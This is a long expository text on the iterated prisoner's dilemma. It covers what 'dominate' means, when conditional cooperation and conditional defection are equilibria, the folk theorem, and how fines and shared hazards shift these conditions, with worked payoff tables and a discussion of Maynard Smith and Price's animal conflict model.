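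Trying to identify the opponent during play runs into the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Li, who wrote the winning program for a later tournament, considered a three-move test that could tell many familiar strategies apart. The test began with a defection, which would have ruled out any later cooperation with Grim. Li's program instead played tit-for-tat for six rounds and then chose a reply to the strategy it had identified. This avoided provoking Grim but could not distinguish between opponents who are never the first to defect. The program therefore missed the chance to exploit unconditional cooperators, but it still won because few of them had entered.

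The proof requires future payoffs to matter enough. With these payoffs, constant defection is a best reply to every strategy if δ is 0.2 or less. Defecting gains at least 1 point in the current round and loses at most 4 points, the difference between 5 and 1, in each later round. Those later losses are worth at most 4δ/(1 − δ) in total, which is no more than 1 when δ is at most 0.2.

### When every strategy is available

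If the set contains every possible strategy and δ is 0.9, no deterministic strategy dominates another that ever plays differently from it. If two deterministic strategies make different moves against some opponent, that opponent sees the same moves from both until the first round in which they differ. A second opponent can play as the first did before that round, defect in that round, and then cooperate forever if the player made the first strategy's move and defect forever otherwise.

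Against this third player, the first strategy earns at most 1 point less than the second in the round where the two differ. In every later round, the first earns at least 3 points and the second at most 1. Measured from the round where they differ, this later advantage totals at least 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 points, so the first strategy earns more overall. Swapping the reward and the punishment produces an opponent against whom the second strategy earns more, so neither strategy dominates the other.

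One such opponent for Always cooperate and tit-for-tat defects in the first two rounds, then cooperates forever if the player cooperated in round two and defects forever if not. Always cooperate earns 0.81 × 30 = 24.3 against this opponent, and tit-for-tat earns 9. The opponent is contrived, but dominance requires a strategy to do at least as well as the alternative against every possible opponent, including contrived ones.

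A conditional strategy can therefore dominate an unconditional one only within a restricted set of strategies, and whether it does also depends on the payoffs and δ. For example, Tit-for-tat weakly dominates Always cooperate when the only other strategy is Always defect.

### Other meanings of "dominate"

In ordinary speech, dominating may mean beating the other player. Axelrod notes that tit-for-tat never does this, because it never defects more often than its opponent. In the table, tit-for-tat earns 9 against a constant defector's 14, and 23.7 against a suspicious player's 26.3. Always defect never finishes behind anyone, but two constant defectors earn only 10 each. Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments by doing well on average across many opponents.

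In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson use "dominate" to mean control over the opponent's score. They show that a player can set the other's score whatever the other does, or enforce a relation between the two scores that favours themselves. An opponent who only adapts to earn as much as possible then does best by giving in. This control does not make the strategy better than every alternative. Against a constant defector, a player using it still cannot earn more than 10. García and van Veelen add that such strategies can help cooperation get started in an evolving population but are never a stable outcome of evolution.

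A strategy can also be called dominant because it is the most common in a population. Fernández Domingos and Han use the word this way when they report that suspicious tit-for-tat becomes dominant at intermediate levels of risk in their simulations of the AI race game. Whether it also dominates in the game-theoretic sense depends on the game's payoffs.

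## When conditional cooperation and conditional defection are equilibria

No strategy is a best reply to every opponent, but a strategy can be a best reply to itself, in which case two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. Whether a conditional strategy is a best reply to itself depends on how the continuation probability δ compares with certain ratios of the payoffs. The conditions below allow for a player switching to any other strategy, not just one from a short list.

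### Two Grim players

Two Grim players cooperate throughout, so each earns R/(1 − δ). Suppose one of them thinks about defecting in the first round. The other will then defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect forever too. The player who defects gets T once and P in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

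δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the critical value of δ is 2/4 = 0.5. A player who defects gains 2 points at once and loses 2 points in each later round. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the players can expect, on average, at least one more round, which is true when δ is at least 0.5. The same comparison applies if the player waits until round ten to defect.

### Two tit-for-tat players

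Tit-for-tat punishes less severely, because a player who has defected can restore cooperation by cooperating for one round while the opponent defects. The opponent's next move depends only on the player's last move. Every time the opponent is about to cooperate, the player is therefore in the same position as in round one, so some best reply makes the same choice each time. The same holds whenever the opponent is about to defect. To find a best reply, the player only needs to compare cooperating forever, defecting forever, and alternating between defecting and cooperating.

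Defecting forever earns the same against tit-for-tat as against Grim, so it gives the same condition, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Both conditions must hold, so two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if δ is at least the larger of the two ratios. Axelrod gives the same result in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. In the running example the ratios are 0.5 and 0.667, and alternating is the more tempting deviation. At δ = 0.6, cooperating earns 7.5, defecting forever earns 6.5, and alternating earns about 7.8.

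The usual requirement that R exceed (T + S)/2 also keeps (T − R)/(R − S) below 1, so some δ is high enough.

The critical value also depends on which strategies are available. If the players can choose only Always cooperate, Always defect or tit-for-tat, nobody can alternate between cooperating and defecting, and the critical value is 0.5. Adding suspicious tit-for-tat raises it to 0.667, because a suspicious player alternates against tit-for-tat.

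### Two suspicious tit-for-tat players

Two suspicious players defect throughout and earn P/(1 − δ) each. To break this pattern, a player must cooperate first, which lowers their payoff by P − S in that round and leads the opponent to cooperate in the next. The player can then keep cooperating or alternate between defecting and cooperating.

Cooperating forever earns S + δR/(1 − δ). It doesn't pay if

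δ ≤ (P − S)/(R − S).

Alternating, starting with cooperation, earns S, T, S, T and so on, which comes to (S + δT)/(1 − δ²). It doesn't pay if

δ ≤ (P − S)/(T − P).

In the running example these ratios are 1/3 and 1/4, so conditional defection is an equilibrium only if δ is 0.25 or less. When δ is 0.25, the game lasts one and a third rounds on average.

Two players who always defect make the same moves as two suspicious tit-for-tat players, but they are in equilibrium at every δ because neither would respond to cooperation. A suspicious tit-for-tat player would cooperate in return, so cooperating first is worthwhile if enough rounds remain. At δ = 0.9, a player who switched from suspicious tit-for-tat to Always cooperate would earn 27 instead of 10.

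### Between the two critical values

Conditional defection is thus an equilibrium only when δ is low enough, and conditional cooperation only when δ is high enough. With the running payoffs, neither strategy is a best reply to itself when δ lies between 0.25 and 0.667. The best reply to either is then to alternate between cooperating and defecting, as a tit-for-tat player and a suspicious player do when they meet. Pairing one player of each kind is therefore an equilibrium in exactly this range.

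| Pair of strategies | Equilibrium if | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, twice | any δ | any δ |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat, twice | δ ≤ smaller of (P − S)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P) | δ ≤ 0.25 |
| Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat | (P − S)/(T − P) ≤ δ ≤ (T − R)/(R − S) | 0.25 ≤ δ ≤ 0.667 |
| Grim, twice | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | δ ≥ 0.5 |
| Tit-for-tat, twice | δ ≥ larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | δ ≥ 0.667 |

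The gap appears because T + S is greater than R + P. When T + S is smaller, the ranges overlap. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3, and two suspicious players are in equilibrium when δ is at most 1/2. At δ = 0.4 both kinds of pair are in equilibrium, and which one arises depends on what each player expects of the other.

The two sums are equal in the donation game, where cooperating costs the player c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. The payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and all four ratios reduce to c/b. Conditional cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least c/b and conditional defection if δ is at most c/b.

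### How much forgiveness an equilibrium allows

Generous tit-for-tat lets a share q of defections go unpunished. The same three courses are the only ones to compare, and the algebra gives the same two ratios with δ(1 − q) in place of δ. In the running example,

δ(1 − q) ≥ 2/3.

A player who defects escapes punishment if the game ends or the opponent forgives, and both possibilities weaken the deterrent in the same way. At δ = 0.9, a generous player can forgive at most about 26% of defections, and this limit rises to one third as δ approaches 1. Forgiving more often would repair mistakes faster, but it would also make deliberate defection profitable.

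### Whether players would carry out the punishment

For subgame perfection, the players must also be willing to punish a defection that has already happened, and tit-for-tat generally fails this test.

Suppose Ben defects by mistake. If Ann retaliates, the alternation that follows is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) to her. If she keeps cooperating, she gets R/(1 − δ). The equilibrium condition compares the same two totals, but for Ann to retaliate, alternation must be worth at least as much as cooperation. In the running example, Ann is willing to punish only if δ is at most 2/3, and Ben is deterred from defecting deliberately only if δ is at least 2/3. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn’t Subgame Perfect* accordingly describes tit-for-tat as subgame-perfect at only one value of the discount factor, which it considers unrealistic.

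With the running payoffs, even that value fails. If both players defect in the same round, tit-for-tat makes them defect forever, and each earns 3 at δ = 2/3. A player who cooperated once would start the alternation and earn 6. The single value works only if T − R equals P − S, as in the donation game, where it is c/b.

Grim's punishment is credible in a prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of a single round. Once both players are defecting forever, neither can gain by cooperating. The University of Helsinki's *Repeated games Lecture 10* (2005) points out that the rule has to be worded so that each player defects forever after a defection by either of them. If Grim responded only to the other player's defections, then after defecting by mistake, Ben would have to cooperate in the next round while Ann defected. He would do better to defect and get 1 instead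 of 0. Two players who follow the correctly worded rule are in a subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever δ is 0.5 or more.

In Chicken, the same rule isn't credible. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1, a player who expects the other to defect forever would rather cooperate and get 1 each round than defect and get 0.

A credible punishment need not last forever. Two players could agree that after any defection both will defect for a fixed number of rounds and then cooperate again. With the running payoffs, one round of punishment is too short, because the defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points a round later, when they are discounted. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.618. Longer punishments lower the critical value towards Grim's 0.5.

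Win-stay, lose-shift punishes for one round, so with these payoffs two players using it are not in equilibrium at any δ below 1. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) found in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* that win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation if b is at least 2c in a donation game with endless, equally weighted rounds and no errors. Tit-for-tat and Grim can sustain it whenever b exceeds c.

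### The folk theorem

Steady cooperation and constant defection are only two of the outcomes that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem states, roughly, that an infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for almost every division of the possible gains. It is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Rasmusen (1992) explains that the theorem has several versions, because the claim that many outcomes are equilibria depends on how "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium" are defined.

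All the versions in the table below place two conditions on the average payoffs. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning the players could reach them by mixing the outcomes of a single round in some proportion. Each player must also get more than their minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the running example this value is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

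| Version | Average payoffs it covers | Equilibrium | Condition besides high δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical folk theorem | All feasible payoffs above minimax | Nash | None |
| Friedman (1971) | Feasible payoffs above those of a one-round Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect | None |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, two players | All feasible payoffs above minimax | Subgame-perfect | None |
| Fudenberg and Maskin, three or more | All feasible payoffs above minimax | Subgame-perfect | Full dimensionality |

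The classical proof punishes a deviating player by holding them to their minimax value forever. This may hurt the punishers as much as the player they punish, so the threat may not be credible. Friedman's players return to a one-round equilibrium, as Grim players do. That threat is credible because no player gains by departing from the equilibrium alone, but his theorem can't use harsher punishments.

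This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since the one-round equilibrium already gives both players their minimax value of 1. It matters in Chicken, where the minimax value is also 1. The only one-round equilibrium there that can punish both players has each cooperate with probability one third, and it gives them 5/3 each, so Friedman's theorem doesn't cover an average of 1.5 each.

Earlier proofs relied on ever longer punishments for players who refused to punish, which work only if distant rounds count as much as near ones. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, removed this requirement for two players. After a deviation, each player holds the other to the minimax value for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either departs from the punishment, it starts again.

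With three players, the result can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which all three players always receive the same payoff. Their minimax value is 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them an average below 1/4, because nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the offender equally. The full-dimensionality condition excludes such cases by requiring that the players' payoffs can vary independently.

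The theorem allows some very unequal equilibria. Suppose Ann cooperates in every round while Ben cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and both defect forever after any departure from this pattern. At δ = 0.9, Ann earns about 15.8 in total and Ben about 39.5. Ann would still earn less by departing from the pattern. Defecting in the first round would earn her 14 in total, and if she waited until a round in which Ben defects, she would get 10 from that point on instead of about 14.2. The pattern is therefore subgame-perfect, even though steady cooperation by both would give her 30.

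The number of equilibria can also jump as δ rises. In a prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the players defect in every round of every equilibrium when δ is below 1/2. When δ reaches 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including one in which both players use Grim and cooperate in every round.

A long game with a known last round can be just as hard to predict, because almost any payoffs above minimax can again arise in equilibrium if each of the two players thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational in a particular way. Fudenberg and Maskin show that which payoffs can arise depends on the kind of irrationality. So the theorem shows that patience makes cooperation possible, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than constant defection or an arrangement like Ann and Ben's.

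### Partner strategies and longer memories

Because patient players have so many equilibria, some researchers focus on partner strategies, which keep two players cooperating in every round and give neither a reason to change. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) identifies partner strategies among those that react to the other player's last n moves. In its model, the game never ends and all rounds count equally, so δ is in effect 1. Most of the results concern the donation game.

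A partner that remembers only one round must always cooperate after cooperation. It may forgive a defection, by cooperating in the next round, with a probability of at most 1 − c/b. A constant defector gets b each time the partner forgives, and its average payoff per round must not exceed the b − c that a cooperator gets. If b is three times c, a partner can forgive up to two thirds of defections.

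For longer memories, Glynatsi and colleagues reduce the number of deviations to check in two steps. First, a partner with a memory of n rounds responds only to the opponent's last n moves, so the opponent loses nothing by also responding only to its own last n moves. Second, at least one best reply among the rules of this kind never randomises. That leaves 16 rules to check when n is 2 and 256 when n is 3. Each rule eventually repeats a fixed sequence of moves, and most of the conditions the rules produce are redundant.

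An opponent who repeats a sequence in which a share d of the moves are defections saves dc a round on average compared with full cooperation. To make the sequence unprofitable, the partner's average chance of cooperating against it must be at most 1 − dc/b. For a memory of three rounds, it is enough to check five sequences. The middle column gives the three-move histories that the partner sees, oldest move first.

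| Sequence the opponent repeats | Histories the partner sees | Highest average chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| C D | CDC, DCD | 1 − c/(2b) |
| C C D | CCD, CDC, DCC | 1 − c/(3b) |
| C D D | CDD, DCD, DDC | 1 − 2c/(3b) |
| C C D D | CCD, CDD, DDC, DCC | 1 − c/(2b) |
| D | DDD | 1 − c/b |

With a memory of two rounds, the only deviations to check are constant defection and alternating between cooperation and defection. Tit-for-two-tats fails the condition for alternation at all values of b and c, because it never punishes an opponent who defects every second round. A strategy that answers each defection with two defections qualifies.

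The conditions are simpler for strategies that only count how many of the last n moves were defections. After k defections, a partner using such a strategy may cooperate with a probability of at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b). If b is twice c and n is 3, the limits are 5/6 after one defection, 2/3 after two and 1/2 after three. These strategies remain equilibria against opponents with longer memories.

Outside the donation game there are more conditions, because an opponent's payoff then depends on which moves coincide and not only on how often each player cooperates. If players make mistakes only very rarely, almost all partner strategies remain approximate equilibria, meaning that a player can gain very little by deviating. For more frequent mistakes, Glynatsi and colleagues found that some strategies still sustain cooperation, including generous tit-for-tat and variants that delay punishment, but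 they left open whether others do.

### Which of these strategies evolved

An equilibrium strategy may never arise in practice, so Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated a population of 100 players who at first always defected. New strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating appeared one at a time. Each either took over the population or died out, and it was more likely to take over if it earned more. The benefit of cooperating was twice the cost. They ran twenty simulations of each type for ten or twenty million steps, depending on the length of memory. In every run shown, the most abundant strategy behaved like a partner, cooperating after full cooperation and much less after defections.

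Across a range of costs and selection strengths, cooperation was common only when partner strategies were common. To count as a partner, a strategy had to meet all the inequalities and cooperate at least 95% of the time after full cooperation. Partners did better when cooperation had a low cost and when memory was longer, though longer memory helped much less for strategies that only counted defections. The successful strategies with a memory of two rounds tended to punish a defection more if it happened in the last round than in the round before, although the equilibrium conditions are the same for both. Randomly generated strategies are never perfect partners, and imperfect partners resist newcomers better when they punish promptly.

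Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, extended the analysis to games with any finite number of moves, for strategies that react only to the last move. They cover defecting equilibria as well as cooperative ones. For the donation game with its usual two moves, their theorem gives three classes of equilibria.

| What two such players do together | Chance of cooperating after cooperation | Chance of cooperating after defection |
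|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | At most 1 − c/b |
| Always defect | At most c/b | 0 |
| Use both moves | Higher than after defection by exactly c/b | Lower than after cooperation by exactly c/b |

The middle row shows how often a defecting strategy can return cooperation and still be an equilibrium when the game repeats forever. If it returns cooperation more than a fraction c/b of the time, cooperating with it becomes profitable. Suspicious tit-for-tat always returns cooperation, so it is not an equilibrium.

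The two kinds of tit-for-tat differ only in their first move. When players in such a game occasionally make mistakes, the effect of that move fades, so even this distinction disappears. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) keeps all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 so that long-run payoffs do not depend on the first round. Conditional defection is therefore distinct from conditional cooperation only when early rounds matter to the overall payoff.

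Lesigang and colleagues also simulated a game with a moderate move that costs half as much as full cooperation and gives the other player a benefit of 2. When full cooperation gave a benefit only slightly above 2, the most common equilibria were those in which both players made the moderate move. Full cooperation replaced them as its benefit rose towards 4. At a benefit of 3, two full cooperators already earned more than two moderate players (2 a round against 1.5), yet newcomers displaced the moderate equilibria least often. If the third move instead punishes the other player at a cost to the punisher, players do not constantly punish each other in any equilibrium, and the conditions for full cooperation become easier to meet.

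## How a cost on defection changes the equilibria

So far, the only deterrent to defecting has been the other player's response. Suppose each defection also costs the defector a fixed amount k, as a fine would. Both payoffs for defecting, T and P, fall by k, while R and S stay the same. A small k makes conditional cooperation easier to sustain and conditional defection harder. A larger k can turn the prisoner's dilemma into Chicken, where a player who retaliates does worse in that round than by cooperating.

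### A fixed cost per defection

Two Grim players in a prisoner's dilemma are in equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Replacing T with T − k and P with P − k gives

δ ≥ (T − R − k)/(T − P).

The cost drops out of the denominator because it lowers T and P equally. In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), each point of cost lowers the requirement by 0.25.

In the single-round game, cooperating is the best reply to a defector when k is above P − S, and the best reply to a cooperator when k is above T − R. In the running example, P − S is 1 and T − R is 2. The table shows k = 0 and three positive values of k.

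| k | T, R, P, S after the cost | Single round | Two Grim players | Two tit-for-tat players | Two suspicious tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | δ ≥ 0.5 | δ ≥ 0.667 | δ ≤ 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.5, 3, 0.5, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | δ ≥ 0.375 | δ ≥ 0.5 | δ ≤ 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 3.5, 3, −0.5, 0 | Chicken | δ ≥ 0.143 | δ ≥ 0.167 | Never |
| 2.5 | 2.5, 3, −1.5, 0 | Cooperation dominates | Any δ | Any δ | Never |

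At k = 1.5 the formula gives a minimum δ of 0.125 for Grim, slightly below the 0.143 in the table. The formula assumes that a player who defects once will keep defecting, which is the best course in a prisoner's dilemma. But at this k the game is Chicken, and the player does better to cooperate after the first defection, earning 0 a round instead of −0.5. Deterring that plan requires a δ of at least 1/7, which is the 0.143 in the table.

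Conditional defection is not an equilibrium at any positive δ once k reaches P − S. Two suspicious tit-for-tat players defect throughout, and only the loss of P − k − S in that round keeps either from cooperating first. When k reaches P − S, this loss is zero, and cooperating first still brings cooperation in return. If players are more patient, a lower k is enough to end the equilibrium. At δ = 0.2, any k above 0.2 is enough. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium until k exceeds 1, whatever δ is.

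At k = 2.5, a player in a single round should cooperate whatever the other does. Repetition can still support other outcomes. For example, Ann and Ben could take turns defecting, each threatening to defect forever if the other departs from the pattern. A player whose turn it is to defect could earn 3 instead of 2.5 by cooperating, but would then face constant defection and earn at most 0 in every later round. Taking turns is therefore a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.41. At δ = 0.9, it gives the players about 13.2 and 11.8, whereas always cooperating would give them 30 each. The threat is not credible, but by the folk theorem, a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the same average payoffs exists if the players are patient enough.

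### Who yields after a defection

At k = 1.5 the game is Chicken, and Grim's punishment is no longer credible because each player gets half a point less per round from mutual defection than from yielding. If Ben defects and both players are then supposed to defect forever, Ann has as much reason to yield as Ben does. If she yields, Ben gains from having defected. Grim is still a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 0.143, since two Grim players never have to carry out the punishment, but it isn't subgame-perfect at any δ.

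The players can solve this by agreeing in advance on who yields. After a defection by one player, that player cooperates forever while the other defects. If both defect in the same round, they ignore it and go on cooperating. The punishment is credible because one player yielding while the other defects is already an equilibrium of a single round of Chicken. Ben would lose half a point by refusing to yield, and Ann would lose half a point by cooperating with him. Ben gets T − k once and S from then on, so the threat deters him if

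δ ≥ (T − k − R)/(T − k − S),

which is 0.5/3.5, or about 0.143, at k = 1.5. This is the same requirement as for Grim's Nash equilibrium, but the players would now carry out the punishment.

The punishment is harsh if Ben defected by mistake. At δ = 0.9, his total from that round onwards is 3.5, while Ann gets 0 + 0.9 × 35 = 31.5, more than the 30 she would have earned if he had cooperated. She therefore has no reason to forgive him. A shorter punishment avoids this. If Ben yields for one round and both players then return to cooperation, he gains 0.5 in the round he defects and loses 3 in the next, so a δ of 1/6 is enough to deter him. At δ = 0.9, Ben loses 2.2 points in total from a mistake and Ann loses about 2.6. CAPRI, the three-round-memory strategy described earlier, repairs a mistake with the same sequence of moves.

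Both versions depend on the players agreeing about who defected first and on Ann expecting Ben to yield. If he could convince her that he never would, her best reply would be to yield herself.

### When retaliation costs more than it gains

A cost on defection also falls on players who defect only in retaliation. The next table repeats the earlier comparison of four strategies at δ = 0.9, now with k = 1.5. Each entry is the expected total for the strategy on the left.

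| | Against Always cooperate | Against Always defect | Against Tit-for-tat | Against Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 27 |
| **Always defect** | 35 | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | −4.5 | 30 | 16.6 |
| **Suspicious tit-for-tat** | 30.5 | −5 | 18.4 | −5 |

With the cost, Always cooperate weakly dominates tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat incurs the cost each time it retaliates, so it earns less than Always cooperate against both strategies that start by defecting. Without the cost, tit-for-tat earned 9 against a constant defector, while Always cooperate earned 0.

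Two tit-for-tat players are still in equilibrium, since neither can earn more than 30 against the other. The cost removes mutual defection as an equilibrium but creates a lopsided one, in which a constant defector and a constant cooperator are best replies to each other, with totals of 35 and 0. If players stop retaliating because of the cost, their opponents gain by exploiting them. The lopsided equilibrium exists when k is between 1 and 2. Above 2, the defector would also do better to cooperate.

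A fine could apply only to a player who defects while the other cooperates, which would exempt retaliation. This lowers T by k but leaves P unchanged. At k = 1.5, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and Grim is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. At k = 2.5, the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Because defecting against a defector is never fined, the threat of mutual defection stays credible, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however large the fine is.

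### Risks and hazards

The cost of defection is often a risk. If players care only about their expected totals, a 10% chance of losing 15 points with each defection has the same effect as a fixed cost of 1.5 points. The results change if the size of the risk depends on what the other player does, or if the other player shares the harm.

Suppose first that only a defector who wins bears the risk. In each round, a defector is sure to beat a cooperator, while two defectors are equally likely to win. If winning by defection has an expected cost of k, defecting against a cooperator earns T − k, and mutual defection earns each player P − k/2. Mutual defection then remains an equilibrium of the single round until k reaches 2(P − S), twice as high as before. In the running example this threshold is 2, and defecting against a cooperator also stops earning more than cooperating at k = 2. The game therefore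 changes from a prisoner's dilemma to one in which cooperation dominates, without becoming Chicken in between. At k = 1.5, Grim needs a δ of about 0.154 to sustain cooperation, and its punishment is credible. The race game's private risk also falls only on the winner, but it depends on how often the winner played unsafe over the whole race.

Now suppose that after any round with a defection, there is a chance h that the game ends for both players. They keep what they have earned but lose the rounds that would have followed. After a defection, another round follows with probability δ(1 − h), written e below. Two Grim players are in equilibrium if

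R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + eP/(1 − e).

At h = 1, any defection ends the game at once. The right-hand side is then T, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − R/T. In the running example, even certain termination lowers Grim's requirement only from 0.5 to 0.4. A player who defects against Grim already expects only 1 point a round afterwards, so ending the game takes away little more. The hazard also does not change the immediate gain from defecting.

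More forgiving strategies benefit more from the hazard.

| Hazard h | Two Grim players | Two tit-for-tat players | Two players who always cooperate | Two suspicious tit-for-tat players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ ≥ 0.5 | δ ≥ 0.667 | Never | δ ≤ 0.25 |
| 0.5 | δ ≥ 0.431 | δ ≥ 0.431 | δ ≥ 0.571 | δ ≤ 0.465 |
| 1 | δ ≥ 0.4 | δ ≥ 0.4 | δ ≥ 0.4 | Any δ |

When h = 1, defection ends the game, and that is the only punishment. Whether the players would have retaliated makes no difference, so even two unconditional cooperators can be in equilibrium.

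The last column shows that a shared hazard makes conditional defection easier to sustain, whereas a fixed cost made it harder. When both players open with a defection, neither can avoid the hazard by cooperating alone, because the other's defection still triggers it. The hazard also makes the game less likely to last long enough for a player to benefit from opening with cooperation. Constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium at every h, so a shared hazard can do great harm to two defectors without giving either a reason to stop.

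### Retaliation in dangerous fights

In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer refrain from striking an opponent that has turned away. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked how natural selection could favour such restraint if an individual that fought without limits would win more often. They looked for an advantage to the individual, whereas the usual explanation was that restraint benefited the species.

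In their computer model, two animals take turns to fight conventionally, attack dangerously or retreat. Each dangerous attack has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then has to retreat. Winning is worth 60 points and a serious injury costs 100. An attack that causes no serious injury costs the animal it hits 2 points, and uninjured animals get up to 20 points for a short contest. The model has five strategies:

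- Mouse never attacks dangerously, and retreats at once from an opponent that does. Later versions call it Dove.
- Hawk always attacks dangerously.
- Bully attacks an opponent that fights conventionally, but reverts to conventional fighting when the opponent attacks, and retreats from a second attack.
- Retaliator fights conventionally unless the opponent attacks, and then attacks in return.
- Prober-Retaliator does the same, but now and then tries an attack and continues if the opponent doesn't fight back.

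Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against Hawk | Against Bully | Against Mouse | Against Retaliator | Against Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −19.5 | 74.6 | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 |
| **Bully** | 4.9 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| **Mouse** | 19.5 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
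| **Retaliator** | −22.3 | 57.1 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | −20.1 | 59.4 | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 |

A population of Hawks is not stable, because a Mouse or a Bully among them earns more than they do. In a population of Retaliators, no newcomer earns more than the residents' 29.0. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a rare alternative cannot displace once nearly everyone uses it.

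By their own definition, however, Retaliator is not an evolutionarily stable strategy. Mouse earns 29.0 against Retaliator, the same as Retaliator earns against itself. When a newcomer ties in this way, the definition requires the resident strategy to earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against its own kind. Retaliator fails this test because it and Mouse both earn 29.0 against Mouse. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Once they make up more than about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator earns more than Retaliator by exploiting them.

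A simpler game with only Hawk, Dove and Retaliator shows how this weakness depends on the cost of fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and a wound costs 10. Two Hawks are equally likely to win or be wounded, so each expects (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A Hawk and a Retaliator also expect −3 each when they meet. A Hawk takes the whole prize from a Dove. If neither player is a Hawk, they share the prize peacefully and get 2 each. Dove weakly dominates Retaliator because it does as well as Retaliator against Doves and Retaliators, but gets 0 instead of −3 against a Hawk. In the 1973 model, Mouse doesn't dominate Retaliator, because Retaliator does much better against Bullies.

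If Doves spread by chance among Retaliators, Hawks can invade once the Doves' share exceeds w/(v + w), where v is the prize and w is the cost of a wound. This threshold is about 71% with the numbers above and about 91% if a wound costs 40. A higher cost of wounds does not break the tie between Dove and Retaliator, but it raises the share of Doves needed for Hawks to invade.

In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, Zeeman analyses a four-strategy version of the conflict model and makes a further correction. Retaliator is only a weak attractor, and the game is unstable, meaning tiny changes in its payoffs can change how the population evolves. In a stabilised version, Retaliator becomes a proper attractor, but so does a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. The averages from 1973 already allow such a mixture. With about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, both earn 20.4, while a rare Mouse would earn 19.5,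 a Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a Retaliator 11.4. Retaliation can therefore keep attackers out of a peaceful population but may be unable to spread where attacks are already common. Zeeman suggests that the mixture could help explain how pecking orders evolve.

The danger of injury favours caution only if it comes from retaliation. According to Maynard Smith and Price, raising the cost of injury from 100 to 500 points would favour cautious strategies more strongly. But if a single attack caused serious injury 90% of the time, Hawk would become stable, because the first attack would usually leave the opponent unable to retaliate. Hawk would also do best if retreating unharmed cost as much as an injury, as it might for an animal with only one chance to mate. A dangerous attack harms the opponent, whereas the defector bears the fixed cost k whatever the opponent does.

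Animals can also base their caution on fights they have watched. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) extends the Hawk–Dove game to include bystanders who adjust their behaviour towards rivals they have seen fighting. Selection favours some eavesdropping whenever losing an escalated fight costs more than the prize is worth.

### When defection makes the next game worse

A defection can also lower payoffs in later rounds, as overfishing does by shrinking next year's stock. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues, 2018) models this with two donation games. Cooperating costs 1 in both, but gives the other player 2 in the first game and 1.2 in the second. They play the first game only if both cooperated in the previous round.

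The simulations used populations of 100 players with memory-one strategies, who made rare mistakes and tended to imitate those who earned more. Players cooperated little when either game was repeated on its own. When defection led to the worse game, the population moved quickly towards full cooperation, mainly through win-stay, lose-shift.

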